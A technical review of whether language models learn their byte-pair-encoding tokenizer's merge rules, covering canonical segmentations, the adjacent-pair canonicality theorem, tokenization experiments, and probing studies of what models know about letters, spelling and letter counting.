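# Do language models encode their tokenizer's merge rules?

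## How a tokenizer cuts text, and what a model sees of it

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a whole word or part of one and sometimes a single character. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with an integer, so the model receives numbers rather than letters. The tokens that a model can read and write form a fixed list, its vocabulary. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and supplies most of the examples below. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a vocabulary size of 128,000 for a current Chinese model. Developers choose the vocabulary before they train the model and usually don't change it afterwards.

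*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) explains that the model uses a token's integer only to look up a row in its embedding table, which has one row per token. For token 262, which is "the" with a space in front, the model looks up row 262. That row is a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest, and the rest of the network receives nothing else about the token. These numbers start out random and are set by training. At the start, then, row 262 has nothing in common with row 1169, which belongs to "the" without the space, and neither row shows that its token contains a t, an h and an e. The model has to learn anything about spelling from the contexts in which tokens appear. This is not always easy, because the tokenizer can cut similar strings differently. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, keeps the number 127 whole but cuts 677 in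 two.

### How byte-pair encoding learns its rules

Most language models use byte-pair encoding, or BPE, to split text into tokens. Examples include OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, three generations of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Anthropic's early Claude models (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*).

The method began in 1994 as a way to compress data, and Karpathy and Turgutlu demonstrate it on the toy string aaabdaaabac. The most common pair of adjacent symbols is aa, and replacing it everywhere with a new symbol Z gives ZabdZabac. Replacing ab with Y then gives ZYdZYac, and replacing ZY with X gives XdXac. The string has shrunk from eleven symbols to five, while the vocabulary has grown from four symbols to seven. The merge list is these three replacements, in order.

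A real tokenizer runs the same loop over a large body of text. It starts from single bytes, the units in which computers store text. A plain English letter takes one byte, and other characters take up to four. The vocabulary includes all 256 possible bytes, so the tokenizer can encode any text. The training program counts every pair of adjacent pieces, joins the most common pair wherever it occurs, adds the joined piece to the vocabulary, puts the rule at the end of the list, and counts again. GPT-2's list has 50,000 rules, each of which adds one token. These tokens, the 256 bytes and one marker for the end of a document make up the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary.

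Each rule in a merge list joins the pair that was most common in the tokenizer's training text after the earlier rules had been applied. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Mixture Inference* that the order of the rules is therefore a record of pair frequencies in that text. They used this record to infer that the text was 99% English for GPT-2 and 63% computer code for GPT-3.5. They also note that the complete merge list can be rebuilt from the vocabulary sorted by order of creation. GPT-2's token numbers follow that order, so the numbers and spellings together are enough to recover the whole merging procedure, but a model that uses the numbers only to look up rows gets no benefit from this.

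Before any merging, a cruder step called pre-tokenization splits the text at spaces and punctuation, and no merge may cross those splits. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) gives the example of "I'm fine.", which splits into I, 'm, fine and the full stop. Radford and colleagues blocked merges between different kinds of character because BPE had been using separate vocabulary slots for dog., dog! and dog?. They made an exception for spaces, which is why so many GPT-2 tokens begin with one. The splits come from a hand-written pattern that has quirks. GPT-2's pattern separates the 's in "OpenAI's" but not in "OpenAI Inc.'s", where it groups the apostrophe with the full stop. A model that had learned the merge list perfectly would still need this pattern to predict every split.

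### How it encodes new text

To encode a text, the tokenizer breaks each pre-token into bytes and replays the list. At each step it takes the neighbouring pair whose rule stands earliest, joins that pair, and repeats until no rule fits. Hayase and colleagues print the first 50 rules of GPT-2's list, which is enough to follow the word "the" with its space (written ␣) all the way:

| Rule | Place in the list | Pieces afterwards |
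|---|---|---|
| (start) | | ␣, t, h, e |
| ␣ + t | 1 | ␣t, h, e |
| h + e | 3 | ␣t, he |
| ␣t + he | 7 | ␣the |

A procedure that built the word from left to right would have joined ␣t and h at the second step. The list does have a rule for that pair, but it is 39th, and by the time the tokenizer reaches it, the h has already been merged into another token.

This dependence on order produces odd-looking cuts. Vieira and colleagues took short GPT-2 token sequences, turned them into text and encoded the text again. The sequence th|e (the bar marks the cut) came back as the single token "the", as expected, but Th|ing came back as T|hing. The encoder starts with the separate letters T, h, i, n and g. Rule 4 joins i and n, and rule 23 adds the g, which leaves T, h and ing. Two rules could now apply to the h. One joins it to ing and makes token 722, and the other joins it to T and makes token 817.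 Tokens are numbered in the order they were created, so the rule that makes hing comes first and is applied. No rule joins T to hing, so the two remain separate tokens.

BPE does not always produce the longest match or the shortest encoding. A longest-match tokenizer, such as WordPiece's, reads from the left and takes the longest token that fits, so it would never begin with T when Th is in the vocabulary. BPE does this when it splits "Thing" into T|hing. It also encodes "Thinging" as three tokens, T|hing|ing, even though the vocabulary allows two, Th|inging. These cases help test whether a model encodes the merge rules, because someone who knew only the vocabulary and had a general sense of sensible chunks would get them wrong. Predicting T|hing requires knowing the order of the rules or remembering the split from having seen it before.

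### One string, many segmentations

BPE adds tokens and removes none, so the pieces of a long token usually stay available, and other sequences of tokens can spell the same text. Each of these sequences is a segmentation of the text. The one that the tokenizer itself produces is the canonical segmentation, and all the rest are non-canonical. Write τ for the encoder, which turns text into tokens, and κ for the decoder, which turns tokens back into text. Decoding always recovers the text:

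κ(τ(s)) = s for every string s.

Decoding a token sequence v and re-encoding the resulting text returns v only if v is canonical. The usual test for canonicality is therefore to check whether τ(κ(v)) = v. For BPE, Vieira and colleagues prove that it is enough to check each pair of adjacent tokens.

The number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text. A string of n characters has n − 1 gaps, and each gap may or may not hold a cut, which makes 2ⁿ⁻¹ conceivable segmentations. For "table" that is 16, as *Joint Optimization for Greedy Longest-match Tokenization* (2026) works out. A given vocabulary allows fewer, since every piece has to be a token. The exact number is easy to compute from the end of the string backwards. Let N(i) be the number of ways to segment the text from position i onwards, with N = 1 at the very end. Then

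N(i) = Σ N(i + |t|),

where the sum runs over all tokens t that match the text at position i, and |t| is the length of t.

In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count the ways to segment a text, using a diagram in which each path is one segmentation. Under Llama 2's vocabulary, the single word "Tokens" has 52 segmentations. Six letters alone would allow at most 32, so the count presumably includes the space that Llama 2's tokenizer puts in front of a text. The paper's abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ segmentations, of which one is canonical.

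### What reaches the model in training

Developers tokenize the training text before the model receives it, so every string in the data appears only in its canonical segmentation, however large the corpus. For example, GPT-2 has tokens for th and e, and those letters are often adjacent in English text. But the token e never follows the token th in GPT-2's training data, because the rule that joins h and e comes so early in the merge list.

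A model could learn something about the merges from gaps of this kind. It is trained on an enormous number of sequences that follow the merge list, though never shown the list itself, and training penalizes it for any probability it assigns to tokens that do not come next. A perfect model of such data would give every non-canonical sequence a probability of zero. Real models can only get close to zero, because the softmax, the function that produces their output probabilities, gives every token in the vocabulary at least a little probability.

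Language models are usually trained on canonical tokenizations, but some developers split tokens at random during training. BPE-dropout skips merge rules with some probability, and *StochasTok* (2025) describes a method that replaces tokens with pairs of tokens that spell the same text. DeepSeek splits a share of the tokens that combine punctuation with line breaks, a practice that began with the model in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and continues in *DeepSeek-V4*.

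The other exception is reinforcement learning on the model's own output. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the token sequences behind the good ones. The model can write T and then he where the tokenizer would have produced The. It then trains on T|he if the software keeps the original token numbers, but on The if the software keeps only the text and re-encodes it. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes the mismatch between re-encoded text and the model's original tokens as a problem in training agents that work over many turns. Two training frameworks, AReaL and verl Uni-Agent, address it by storing the original tokens and putting them back.

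Models see few non-canonical segmentations during reinforcement learning, at least where anyone has measured it. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, decoded and re-encoded the output of four models with up to about eight billion parameters. Re-encoding changed up to 5.2% of the answers, but never more than 0.08% of the tokens. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, do not go through reinforcement learning. If a base model copes with non-canonical segmentations, and its developers did not split tokens at random, the ability must come from canonical text.

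### The question

Models that have seen only canonical text can, to some degree, read prompts in other segmentations, and they sometimes write non-canonical tokens themselves. *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression*, an August 2026 research agenda by fellows of MARS, an AI safety research programme, starts from this observation. Models may have inferred their tokenizer's merge structure, or they may have learned the distribution of the underlying bytes, so that they in effect work with the spelling. The fellows interpret the evidence more modestly. They think models have learned a partial symmetry, which means they tend to treat different segmentations of a string alike but remain somewhat sensitive to the segmentation, especially as the cuts get finer.

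The fellows note that the tokenizer of a recent model in Alibaba's Qwen series has 248,320 tokens, while the model's training text runs to trillions, so the merge structure is small enough that its size doesn't rule out the stronger explanation. They argue against that explanation using the distance between two segmentations, which they define as the smallest number of splits and joins, all within the vocabulary, that turns one into the other. A model that had the merge structure in its circuits, they argue, would perform equally well however far a prompt was from the canonical segmentation. Performance falls as that distance grows, so they conclude that what models have learned is lossier than the rules.

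This argument has a gap, because a model might encode the rules in some form and still read finely cut text badly. Joining many fragments takes computation, and the model's later layers were trained only on canonical input. Reading such text well would also be weak evidence that a model encodes the rules. The decoder κ needs only the spelling of each token, not the merge list, so a model that encoded its tokens' spellings could in principle read all 10²⁶⁷ segmentations of that abstract equally well without having learned a single merge rule.

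## What encoding the merge rules would mean

The claim that a model encodes its tokenizer's merge rules can mean at least five things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. GPT-2's tokenizer supplies an example again, since it cuts "Thing" into T|hing even though Th and ing are both tokens. A model trained on its output might know any of the following:

- The ordered merge list. The model would hold the rules in some form, including the fact that h + ing comes before T + h. It could then predict the cuts in a string it had never met. It could also work out things that ordinary text never shows, such as how a word looks after the first thousand rules, or how its cuts would change if someone deleted a rule.
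- Which token sequences are canonical. The model would treat T|hing as normal and Th|ing as wrong, without necessarily having anything like a rule that explains the difference. When writing, it would give almost no probability to tokens that the tokenizer could not have put there, even in invented words. The canonicality rate measures this.
- How to turn any segmentation into the canonical one. Given T|h|i|n|g, the model would end up in the same state as if it had read T|hing, and its answers would not get worse as the cuts got finer.
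- That different segmentations spell the same text. The model would answer a question about a "Thing" in the same way however the word was cut. It could do this with no idea which segmentation the tokenizer produces.
- Facts about its tokenizer that it can state. Asked how many tokens "Thing" takes, the model would say two. It might have read this somewhere, and the answer need not have any connection with how the model processes the word.

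Some of these abilities conflict. A model whose hidden states were identical for Th|ing and T|hing could not tell which of the two it had read. The MARS fellows' argument from falling performance concerns only the ability to turn any segmentation into the canonical one.

### The definitions

Vieira and colleagues give definitions that make these differences exact. Let Σ* be the set of all strings and Δ* the set of all token sequences. The encoder τ is then a function from Σ* to Δ*, and the decoder κ is one from Δ* to Σ*. The canonical set D contains every sequence that the encoder can produce:

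D = { τ(s) : s ∈ Σ* }.

The canonicalization function is φ(v) = τ(κ(v)), so that φ(Th|ing) = T|hing. The usual check for canonicality, which they call the round-trip test, becomes

v ∈ D exactly when φ(v) = v.

If v is the encoding of some string s, then decoding v gives s, and encoding s gives v again. Conversely, if decoding v and re-encoding the result gives v, then v is the encoding of the string κ(v), so it belongs to D by definition.

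The merge list specifies how to compute τ. Knowing which sequences are canonical means knowing D, and knowing how to canonicalize a sequence means being able to compute φ. Two segmentations u and v spell the same text when κ(u) = κ(v), a condition that doesn't depend on τ or the merge list.

The canonical set contains as much information as the encoder, because it contains exactly one segmentation of every string. Someone who could only recognize canonical sequences could encode a string by trying its segmentations one by one until they found the canonical one. This would be practical for "Tokens", which has 52 segmentations, but not for a whole abstract with 10²⁶⁷. So a model might have all the information it needs to canonicalize a text but no practical way to do it.

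Canonicalizing also requires looking ahead. Berglund and van der Merwe (2023), in *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*, describe merge lists in which each rule uses the output of the one before it. With the rules (c,d), (b,cd) and (a,bcd), the encoder leaves "abc" as three tokens but merges "abcd" into one. They prove that the encoder never has to look further ahead than a fixed distance, which depends on the merge list and not on the length of the text. Most language models compute their state at each position from the tokens up to that point, so a model that reads a word in fragments may be unable to determine the canonical token until it has read the last fragment.

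### Why adjacent pairs are enough

Vieira and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that a token sequence is canonical under pure BPE exactly when every two adjacent tokens u and v in it form a canonical pair, meaning that φ(u|v) = u|v. A long sequence can therefore be checked one pair at a time, even though the encoder always applies the earliest rule that fits anywhere in the text.

The proof relies on the encoder only joining pieces, never splitting them, so a cut cannot return once a merge has crossed it. Suppose that every adjacent pair in a sequence is canonical, but that the encoder, given the whole text, performs a merge across one of the cuts. Let the first such merge cross the cut between u and v. Every earlier merge stayed inside a single token, so the encoder has built the same pieces inside u and v, in the same order, as it would if given only the text of u and v. The crossing merge was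 the earliest rule that fitted anywhere in the long text, so it is also the earliest that fits in the short one, and the encoder would perform it there too. But then u|v would not be canonical, which contradicts the assumption. So no merge crosses a cut, and the encoder rebuilds each token separately. Similar reasoning shows that every adjacent pair in a canonical sequence must be canonical.

The proof assumes that encoding a token's text by itself produces that same token. This assumption doesn't make the proof less general, because developers could delete any token that failed the condition without changing the tokenizer's output.

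*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains the result similarly and credits it to van Antwerpen and Neubeck. Berglund and van der Merwe came close to it in 2023. They showed that if two canonical sequences share a token, joining the first sequence through that token to the part of the second after it gives another canonical sequence. Joining a sequence's adjacent pairs in this way, one after another, proves the hard half of the theorem.

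Hayase and colleagues note that the result fails for WordPiece and for Unigram, another common method. For example, a longest-match tokenizer with the tokens a, b, c and abc encodes "ab" as a|b and "bc" as b|c, so both pairs pass, but it encodes "abc" as one token rather than a|b|c. This can't happen in BPE, which has to build abc by merging either ab with c or a with bc. Either ab or bc must therefore be a token, so a|b or b|c fails.

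The theorem means that a language model can write canonically without the merge list. It only has to learn which tokens cannot follow the one it has just written, and regularities between neighbouring tokens are among the easiest for a language model to learn.

### Where pre-tokenization breaks the theorem

Real tokenizers use a hand-written pattern to split text into pre-tokens before applying BPE merges, so the same pair of tokens can be canonical in one text and non-canonical in another. Vieira and colleagues give an example with token 198, GPT-2's token for a line break. When "Hi," is followed by two line breaks and the word "I", the pattern puts each line break in its own pre-token. The line breaks can't merge, so the canonical sequence contains token 198 twice. If the text ends after the second line break, the pattern keeps the two together and the encoder merges them into token 628.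 A table with a single label for the pair 198|198 must therefore be wrong for one of these texts.

Under pure BPE, a canonical sequence stays canonical when tokens are removed from its end. The example also breaks this property, because removing the final "I" from its canonical sequence leaves a non-canonical one. Whether a second token 198 is correct therefore depends on what the model writes next.

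To deal with the problem, Vieira and colleagues ran their pair test on canonical text and collected the pairs it wrongly rejected. They added this small set to the test as exceptions, so the test occasionally accepts a non-canonical sequence. The theorem still holds inside each pre-token, where the merging happens.

### The size of the pair table

A full table of pairs for GPT-2 would have 50,257², or about 2.5 billion, entries and take up about 316 megabytes at one bit per entry. The merge list has 50,000 rules that each name two tokens, and it takes up about 200 kilobytes. Vieira and colleagues note that the tokenizer allows nearly all of the pairs, so storing only the forbidden ones would take much less space than the full table. They compute each entry from the merge list when they need it and never build the table.

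To test Th|ing, their method takes the pieces that the encoder forms at the right edge of Th, which are h and Th, and those at the left edge of ing, which are i, in and ing. It looks for a rule that joins a piece on one side to a piece on the other before either piece merges into a larger one. The rule h + ing does this because it comes before T + h in the list, so Th|ing is not a canonical pair. T|hing passes because the only rule that could cross its cut is T + h, and by the time the encoder reaches that rule, it has already merged the h into hing.

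A model has to learn the forbidden pairs from examples, but a pair may be missing from the training text either because the tokenizer forbids it or because people don't write it. For common tokens such as th and e, the absence is obvious, because e would otherwise follow th often. Two rare tokens might never appear together even if the tokenizer allowed them to. A model that had memorized the obvious absences would do well on ordinary text, and only rare pairs would distinguish it from a model that had learned something more like the rules.

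### What tokenized text reveals about the list

Tokenized text reveals some of the order of the merge rules. The lists [(a,b), (b,c)] and [(b,c), (a,b)] contain the same two rules, but the encoder cuts "abc" into ab|c with the first list and into a|bc with the second, so one example is enough to tell them apart. The same is true of T + h and h + ing, which both use the h in "Thing".

With one more rule in each list, the difference can disappear. Consider

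L₁ = [(a,b), (b,c), (ab,c)]

L₂ = [(b,c), (a,b), (a,bc)]

Both lists produce the vocabulary a, b, c, ab, bc, abc. Every merge in them involves a b, and an a or a c can only end up in a token with the b right next to it. It is therefore enough to check what can stand beside each b:

| Beside the b | Merges under L₁ | Merges under L₂ | Result under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a before, c after | a + b, then ab + c | b + c, then a + bc | abc |
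| a before, no c after | a + b | a + b | ab |
| no a before, c after | b + c | b + c | bc |
| neither | none | none | b |

The encoder builds abc through different steps but always ends with the same tokens. The two lists encode every string identically, so no amount of tokenized text can show which one the tokenizer uses.

Ordinary BPE training could produce either list. If the training text consists of the word ab ten times, bc six times and abc five times, a and b are adjacent 15 times and b and c 11 times, so (a,b) becomes the first rule. After that merge, (b,c) occurs six times and (ab,c) five times, which gives L₁. Swapping the counts of ab and bc gives L₂.

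A learner that understood BPE training could use such counts to guess the list, assuming the developers trained the tokenizer and the model on similar text. That assumption is not always safe. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase and colleagues estimate that books made up 23.1% of the text used to train the first Llama's tokenizer, while Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data.

In real merge lists too, some rules can be reordered or removed without changing the tokenization. Berglund and van der Merwe show that the first two rules in [(a,b), (c,d), (ab,cd)] can be swapped without any effect, because they have no pieces in common. They also show that if (a,bc) is added to L₁ in second place, it never applies, because a + b has already merged any b that follows an a. Llama 3's published list contains such unused rules. For "the" with its leading space, it has ␣ + the, ␣t + he and ␣th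 + e, and Hayase and colleagues explain that at most one of the three can ever apply. The others are left over from a conversion between file formats.

Berglund, Martens and van der Merwe (2024), in *Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA*, show how to check by computer whether two merge lists encode every string the same way. They build a finite automaton from each list, a simple machine that reads tokens one at a time and accepts exactly the canonical sequences. If the two automata accept the same sequences, the lists are equivalent. The method requires every rule to use only single characters and pieces made by earlier rules. GPT-2's list meets this condition, but according to Vieira and colleagues, Llama's does not.

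A model therefore cannot learn the full merge list from tokenized text alone, however large the model or the corpus. For a model trained only on such text, "encoding the merge rules" can mean at most encoding an equivalent list or some other procedure with the same output.

A model might still have been trained on the merge list itself. OpenAI publishes the tokenizers of its GPT models, and Hayase and colleagues note that other companies with closed models also release theirs so that customers can estimate costs. Any of these files could end up in training data collected from the web. Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by adding 27,744 merges to the 100,000 in GPT-3.5's, so most of Llama 3's merge list already existed in OpenAI's tokenizer. But a model could recite parts of such a file without using the rules to process its input.

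### Encoding without the merge list

A model that depends on the exact merge order should do worse when its prompts are tokenized without using that order. Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, tested this on one model, Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, which has a vocabulary of 151,645 tokens. Merge lists leak information about training data, so the researchers wanted to know whether developers could do without them after training. They changed only how the prompts were tokenized, and the model generated its answers as usual.

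Two of Sawada and Goyal's encoders need only the vocabulary. One uses longest match, as WordPiece does, and the other finds the segmentation with the fewest tokens. For comparison, they also damaged the merge list by shuffling the rules, cutting off the end of the list, or deleting rules at random together with all the rules that depended on them. In the most extreme version, they deleted 149,802 merges. A last scheme split everything into single characters.

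The tasks were two multiple-choice tests (ARC, on school science, and MMLU, on many academic subjects), translation into English from German and Czech, and continuing the openings of 5,899 scientific papers. COMET scores how well a translation preserves the meaning, and MAUVE scores how closely a set of generated texts resembles human writing. Higher is better throughout:

| Encoding of the prompt | ARC | MMLU | German (COMET) | Czech (COMET) | Continuation (MAUVE) |
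|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BPE | 0.869 | 0.656 | 0.502 | 0.685 | 0.904 |
| Longest match | 0.903 | 0.705 | 0.495 | 0.633 | 0.985 |
| Fewest tokens | 0.863 | 0.678 | 0.494 | 0.633 | 0.927 |
| Shuffled rules | 0.853 | 0.617 | 0.478 | 0.633 | 0.245 |
| Random deletion | 0.860 | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.531 | 0.170 |
| Single characters | 0.860 | 0.624 | 0.479 | 0.520 | 0.399 |

The schemes score similarly on the multiple-choice tests, where even shuffling the rules lowers the score by less than four percentage points. They differ sharply on the continuations, where both vocabulary-only encoders score above standard BPE and all the damaged schemes score far below it. It is hard to see why longest-match prompts should raise the MMLU score by almost five points, since the model was trained on the standard cuts. With one model and one fixed shuffle, small differences in this table probably don't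 mean much.

The vocabulary-only encoders are weakest on Czech. The BLEU score, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, fell from 18.4 with standard BPE to 12.8 with longest match and 13.0 with fewest tokens. It fell to 3.5 with shuffled rules, although shuffled rules scored level with the vocabulary-only encoders on COMET. So the paper's conclusion that merge lists are unnecessary is too strong for at least one of its own tasks.

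The results are weaker evidence about merge order than they seem, because the vocabulary-only encoders mostly agree with BPE. Sawada and Goyal measured how far each scheme's token sequences were from the standard ones, with 0 meaning identical. Longest match averaged 0.165 and fewest tokens 0.139, while shuffled rules, random deletion and single characters all exceeded 0.95. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of ignoring merge order from the effect of changing only a few tokens. It does show that the model can read prompts with a moderate number of non-standard token boundaries, but that doesn't require knowing the merge rules.

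However, the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts each token on average, rose from 84 on standard prompts to 96 with longest match and 156 with fewest tokens. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the schemes divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. Still, they suggest that a model can continue a text well even when it treats the segmentation as unusual.

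Some of the damage may have little to do with merges. In the German translations, Sawada and Goyal compared cases where a small change in the cuts did a lot of harm with cases where a large change did little. The harmful cases tended to involve tokens with unusually short embedding vectors, a sign that those tokens were rare in training. An unfamiliar segmentation can introduce such rare tokens, and the model may then do badly even if it handles unusual cuts between common tokens well.

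## What models know about the letters inside a token

A model that encoded the spelling of every token could recognize Th|ing and T|hing as the same word, but it could not determine from the spellings alone which split the tokenizer produces.

The model's input does not contain these spellings, so, as the forum post *The "spelling miracle"* points out, it is surprising that OpenAI's GPT-3 can spell at all.

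The training text seldom states spellings either. Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, compare them to common-sense facts: people rarely write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them. Some text does spell words out, and alphabetical lists put words with the same first letter together. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, suggest another source, which is the way the tokenizer cuts related words. Their example is "dictionary" in the GPT tokenizer:

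| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| ␣dictionary | ␣dictionary |
| dictionary | d, ictionary |
| ␣dictionaries | ␣diction, aries |
| dictionaries | d, iction, aries |
| dicionary (misspelled) | d, icion, ary |

These five strings use eight different tokens, and the first string shares none with the others. A model predicts text better if it treats them all as forms of one word. It could learn each correspondence separately, but learning the letters in each token would cover them all, including misspellings absent from its training data. Using a sample of the Pile, a large public training corpus, Kaushal and Mahowald estimate that a long word has over 200 tokenizations, counting its variants and misspellings. Every row in the table is canonical, so a model can encounter the same word split in many ways even if it is trained only on canonical segmentations.

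### Probing embeddings for letters

Researchers usually look for knowledge of letters with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property of a token, such as whether it contains the letter "a", from a vector inside a trained model. They leave the model unchanged, train the probe on some tokens and test it on others. For comparison, they train a second probe on random vectors. If the first probe does better, the model's vectors contain information about the property.

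The main weakness of this method is that the model may never use the information the probe finds. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the property. For example, about 12% of English words contain a y, but 85% of adverbs do, so a probe that could only recognize adverbs would still do fairly well on the letter y.

Kaushal and Mahowald trained a separate probe for each letter to detect whether a token contained it, using the token embeddings of several models. Half of the tokens in each test contained the letter. To stop the probe from exploiting similar words, they kept forms of the same word, such as "walk" and "walked", together in either the training set or the test set. They measured performance with F1, which penalizes both missed letters and false alarms and is about 50 by chance here. The average F1 was 93.7 for GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters;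 84.3 for GPT-2; and 67.6 for GloVe, an older set of word vectors. Random vectors scored between 47 and 54.

These averages are probably too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, point out that the published figures match the original paper's chart only for the letter z. Rare letters were the easiest to detect, and GPT-J's scores for a, e, o and u were between 83 and 86. When Sato and Sasano repeated the test over the whole alphabet, the probe was right 88.0% of the time for GPT-J and 79.4% for GPT-2. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe that detected only length would beat chance. To control for this, they matched token lengths, and the scores fell to 84.0% and 75.5%, still far above the 50% expected from guessing.

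An embedding could encode which letters a token contains without encoding how to spell it. To test for spelling, Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, built a probe that spells out whole tokens from their embeddings. They trained it on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others. The probe spelled 32.9% of the test tokens correctly from the embeddings of a medium-sized GPT-2, and none from random vectors. Some of this success came from similar words, since a probe that has learned to spell "dog" can easily guess "dogs". When they removed the test tokens' close neighbours and other forms of the same words from the training set, the score fell to 16.5%.

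Itzhak and Levy also tested whether a model benefits from knowing its tokens' spellings in advance. Before training a new copy of RoBERTa-Large, a model that learns by filling in missing words, they trained its embeddings until a newly trained probe could use them to spell 93.5% of the tokens it hadn't seen. The advantage soon vanished, and after 1,000 training steps the model's error on held-out text stayed within 0.01 of that of a model with ordinary random embeddings. They suggest that models quickly learn as much spelling as they need. The result would also look the same if predicting ordinary text hardly required spelling.

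Letter order matters when comparing segmentations, because "on" and "no" contain the same letters. Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, tested length, substrings and letter positions separately. For Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, their probe predicted a token's length with a typical error of about 0.6 letters. It did much worse at identifying the letter in a given position, with 51.4% correct when counting from the start and 41.9% when counting from the end. Some of these errors may come from the method, because in a whole-word version of the test the probe reached only 83.5% even for CANINE, a model that reads single characters.

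Their probe also detected whether one token was a substring of another, scoring 99.9 out of 100. This score means little because they tested all pairs of tokens, and the answer for nearly every pair is no. Word2Vec, an even simpler set of word vectors than GloVe, scored 99.7. Kaushal and Mahowald ran a fairer version with equal numbers of yes and no answers, in which GPT-J scored 86.6 and random vectors scored 70.0.

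### How a model spells a token out

Models can spell many tokens even when probes fail to find the spellings in their embeddings. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four models with about seven billion parameters each a few examples of words followed by their letters, then asked them to spell single tokens of five or more letters. Llama 3 spelled 94.4% of them perfectly, and Amber, the weakest model, spelled 58.9%. But a probe on Llama 3's embeddings found the first letter just over 80% of the time and was less accurate for each later letter.

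Hiraoka and Inui conclude that embeddings do not contain the full spelling of a token and that later layers reconstruct it. The embedding must at least identify the token, though, because the later layers have no other source of information about it. The spelling can be stored in the weights of those layers and retrieved the way a country's capital would be. A probe trained on the embeddings of other tokens doesn't use those weights, so its failure doesn't show that the spelling is missing from the model.

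To find out where the lookup happens, they probed the hidden state from which the model predicts the next letter, layer by layer. Accuracy was moderate in the early layers and mostly dipped in the middle ones. It then jumped at a point they call the breakthrough, which in Llama 3 comes about 45% of the way through the network. In three of the four models, the breakthrough layer was also the one that drew most heavily on the position of the token being spelled. Probes on the last layers were almost perfect, as expected, since the model computes its next letter from those states.

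Hiraoka and Inui also switched off the 100 neurons in Llama 3 that contributed most to each letter. Accuracy fell modestly when they switched off the neurons for the first or second letter, and much more when they switched off those for later letters. They take this as a sign that models use a general mechanism for the start of a word and more specialized ones for later letters.

They describe spelling out as a learned task and do not expect success at it to carry over to spelling backwards or inserting letters. This leaves an important gap for the comparison of Th|ing with T|hing, where a model would have to retrieve the letters without being asked to spell. The experiment only shows that a model can retrieve them when asked to.

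### Counting letters and finding positions

The best-known test of letter knowledge is to ask how many r's there are in "strawberry". Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, put questions of this kind to seven models, using strings of four to ten characters. The models had to answer with a number alone, so they could not spell the word out first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models:

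| Model | Count one letter | Count distinct letters | Find first occurrence | Find last occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.2 | 44.8 | 54.2 | 41.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 57.9 | 38.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.7 | 30.6 | 20.8 | 15.9 |

All four models do best at counting one letter, and all except GPT-4o do clearly worst at finding its last occurrence. This agrees with Hiraoka and Okazaki's finding that embeddings reveal little about letter positions.

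Uzan and Pinter then looked at whether the way the tokenizer splits words could explain the errors. When GPT-4o counted a letter in a word, the number of tokens made almost no difference, and its accuracy depended more on how often the letter occurred. When it had to find a letter, it made more mistakes if the token containing the letter was longer. Token length was the best predictor of these errors, but the correlation was only about −0.25, so it accounts for roughly 6% of the variation.

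Counting also tests more than knowledge of letters. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's in strings of 10 to 20 a's and b's. With step-by-step reasoning, the model was right 45.7% of the time on plain strings and 96.8% of the time when punctuation kept each letter in its own token. So it could count, but it had trouble when tokens contained more than one letter.

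Newer models do better on the famous question of how many r's are in "strawberry", but this may be weak evidence of what they know. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic answering it correctly in November 2025 and then failing on slight variations. Google's Gemini failed on a version that misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and included a confusing parenthesis. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. The researchers selected the paper's few example conversations because the models failed in them, so the examples do not show how common such failures were.

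*SubTokenTest* (2026) uses practical tasks that depend on the characters inside tokens. Small models did badly, and the accuracy of reasoning models rose and then fell as they wrote longer chains of reasoning. All of these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. A correct answer from a newer model would not necessarily show that its embeddings contain a word's letters, because a model that is allowed to write out the word or run a program can count the letters without them.

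Besides spelling, models learn something from text about how words sound. In *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, Liao and Shi (2026) trained probes to recognize rhymes, using only rhyming pairs that differ in their last three letters, such as "night" and "kite". The probe on the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B was correct 79.8% of the time, compared with about 50% for random vectors. Another probe on the same model explained 71% of the variation in words' syllable counts.

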